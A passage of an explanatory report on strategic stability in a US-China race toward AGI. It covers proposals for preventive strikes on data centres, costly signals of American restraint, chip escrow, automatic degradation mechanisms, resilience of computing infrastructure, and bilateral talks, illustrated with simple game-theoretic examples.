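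Stokes nevertheless wants American officials to run a scenario exercise on how they could keep China from building AGI and when they would act. The options include espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, possibly before China succeeds. Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Yet Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (Developpez.com). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might or might not use them would be the height of recklessness.

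Planning an attack could make one less likely if the exercise is honest. Officials would have to say which buildings they would hit, how they would know that China was close to AGI, and what they would do when China responded. If they had no good answers, a future president would be less likely to order strikes in a panic. Stokes himself expects that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, which would leave the planners without a clear trigger.

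China's leaders could take American planning as a warning not to bid for dominance, as the theory of mutual malfunction requires. But they could also conclude that the United States will attack whenever China gets close to it. They would then have reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make Chinese progress harder to observe and increase the risk of an attack based on bad information.

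Stokes also makes a more reassuring recommendation, that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A country that is behind but expects to copy the leader has less reason to attack it. Delaney makes the same argument about China.

### Promising restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that doing so would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a strong rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

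They identify two problems that make promises of restraint hard to believe. One is the power shift problem, an extreme form of the commitment problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean nothing to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly rich and strong. The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. A president who sincerely wants peace may leave office or become more ambitious when domination looks easy.

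Governments can make promises more believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals into four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow written rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
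| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may be too small to matter |

A simple game shows the weaknesses. An aggressive leader gains V by dominating the laggard but loses m if this breaks a promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V. If V is 100 and m is 20, breaking the promise still brings a net gain of 80. A sunk cost of 20 deters the leader even less, because it has already lost the 20 and gains the full 100 by attacking. An aggressive leader will accept that loss in advance if it prevents an early attack by the laggard, so accepting it can't reveal which kind of leader it is.

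Patell and Guest find an odd exception: an aggressive leader might decline to make the promise, and so reveal that it is aggressive, if it would rather fight now than hold back later and let its rival catch up. The penalty would then have to exceed V by at least the cost of the early war. If V is 100 and a war costs 30, the penalty must be at least 130, and it is hard to think of one that large for a state that nobody can defeat.

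These results assume that the laggard is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A less certain laggard needs less reassurance. Suppose it loses 30 by attacking now and 100 if the leader later dominates it. If attacking would certainly prevent domination, the laggard should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 30% likely. The laggard in the earlier example gave each of three conditions a 70% chance, which put domination at 34%, so it would attack. A modest and imperfect signal could lower each estimate to 65%, which would reduce the combined probability to 27%, and the laggard would wait.

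#### Taking the option away

A stronger approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes domination very difficult or impossible rather than just discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or that refuse to. If rivals fully believed the guarantee, they would have no reason to fear American intentions.

The technical obstacles are serious. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove much of its training to refuse. Rivals would have to check every known system and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. An apparently harmless model could still make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider making each generation pass its restrictions to the next, but warn that this could lock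 in mistakes that people would later want to correct.

For the near term, they suggest combining several weaker measures. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The US government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. But publicising such rules might lead rivals to think the United States was close to a new weapon.

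Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the effect would depend heavily on the details. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. A similar law might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert attacks are another gap, because exceptions to the reporting rules can keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

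#### Hostages, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that no government is likely to accept soon. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice. An escrow of $300 billion is 1% of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.1% if AI makes that economy ten times larger. (They suggest historical artefacts as one possible asset, because AI would not make those more abundant.)

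Computer chips look more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. If its forces were dominant, the United States might try to take the chips back, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked. Other enemies could also attack the chips. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

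An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would need to make up a large part of the American arsenal and resist deception by both sides, since its owner could also fake an enemy attack to unlock it. A simpler version would disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace, which requires tracking the missile's location but not determining who started a war.

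The third mechanism, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy able to fake the evidence could disable American forces just before attacking them. Patell and Guest compare the idea to the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which took effect unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But diplomats had weeks to discuss the snapback, while automatic degradation might take effect in seconds.

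The modest measures therefore seem more useful than the ambitious ones, at least while rivals remain unsure what AI can do. But they are hard to reconcile with public planning for preventive strikes. A Chinese official who read both an American pledge to respect sovereignty and an American list of Chinese data centres would probably take the list more seriously.

### Making the gap less dangerous

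Resilience requires much less trust, because a state that can survive a faster rival's attack has less to fear from falling behind, whatever the rival promises. Hidden launchers, spare command posts and reserves make it less dangerous to wait in a crisis, but their effect on the preventive motive depends on when they become operational.

Suppose a patient laggard's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. The 30-point fall exceeds Powell's threshold of 25 points, so the laggard attacks. If new reserves will raise its later chance to 0.2, the fall is only 20 points and it waits. But if reserves already in place raise its chance by ten points both now and later, the fall is still 30 points and it attacks. Defences that the laggard expects to have in two years may therefore reduce its incentive to strike early more than defences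 it already has, if it believes they will arrive on time.

The leader can also protect itself. Suppose its most advanced AI project uses 20% of the country's computing power, spread over many sites, and a rival destroys 60% of the total. The surviving 40% could still run the project at full size if the government took capacity from other users. The rival would have to destroy more than 80% to leave the project short. A laggard that understood this would have less reason to strike, because it would gain little.

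Protecting data centres would undermine deterrence by sabotage, because a laggard can't threaten ones that would survive its attack. Governments would have to choose between the two. Leaving data centres exposed might restrain a leader from seeking dominance, but it also makes them a tempting target, much as the MX missile was. Protecting them removes that temptation but leaves the laggard more dependent on the leader's restraint.

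The strategy Mueller calls "protect and preempt" involves a similar conflict. Protecting one's own forces gives a rival less reason to attack, but preparing to strike the rival's weapons gives it more, since it may lose them by waiting. A rival that sees both can't easily tell whether the protection is meant to help the state survive a war or start one safely.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

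Several of these proposals require the two governments to talk regularly. When President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Stokes wants such a channel to cover the possible arrival of AGI. He did not expect a breakthrough at the talks planned for Washington in September, and said the best outcome would be for both sides to find them constructive.

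Talks like these require little of a government, so one that planned to dominate its rival would take part too. Patell and Guest still see several uses for them. Regular contact gives each side repeated evidence about the other's aims, which helps when those aims may change. It also lets the leader find out whether its rival believes its assurances. In the Nanjing experiment, non-binding messages roughly halved the rate of preventive attack, though the students had an obvious fair split to agree on.

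A channel could also help with the more immediate problem of accidents being mistaken for attacks. If a software fault made a large American training run fail without an obvious explanation, officials might suspect Chinese sabotage and prepare to retaliate. China could deny responsibility through the channel, but a guilty government would issue the same denial. The denial would be more credible if the two sides had already agreed what evidence to exchange after such a failure, and had practised doing so over smaller incidents.
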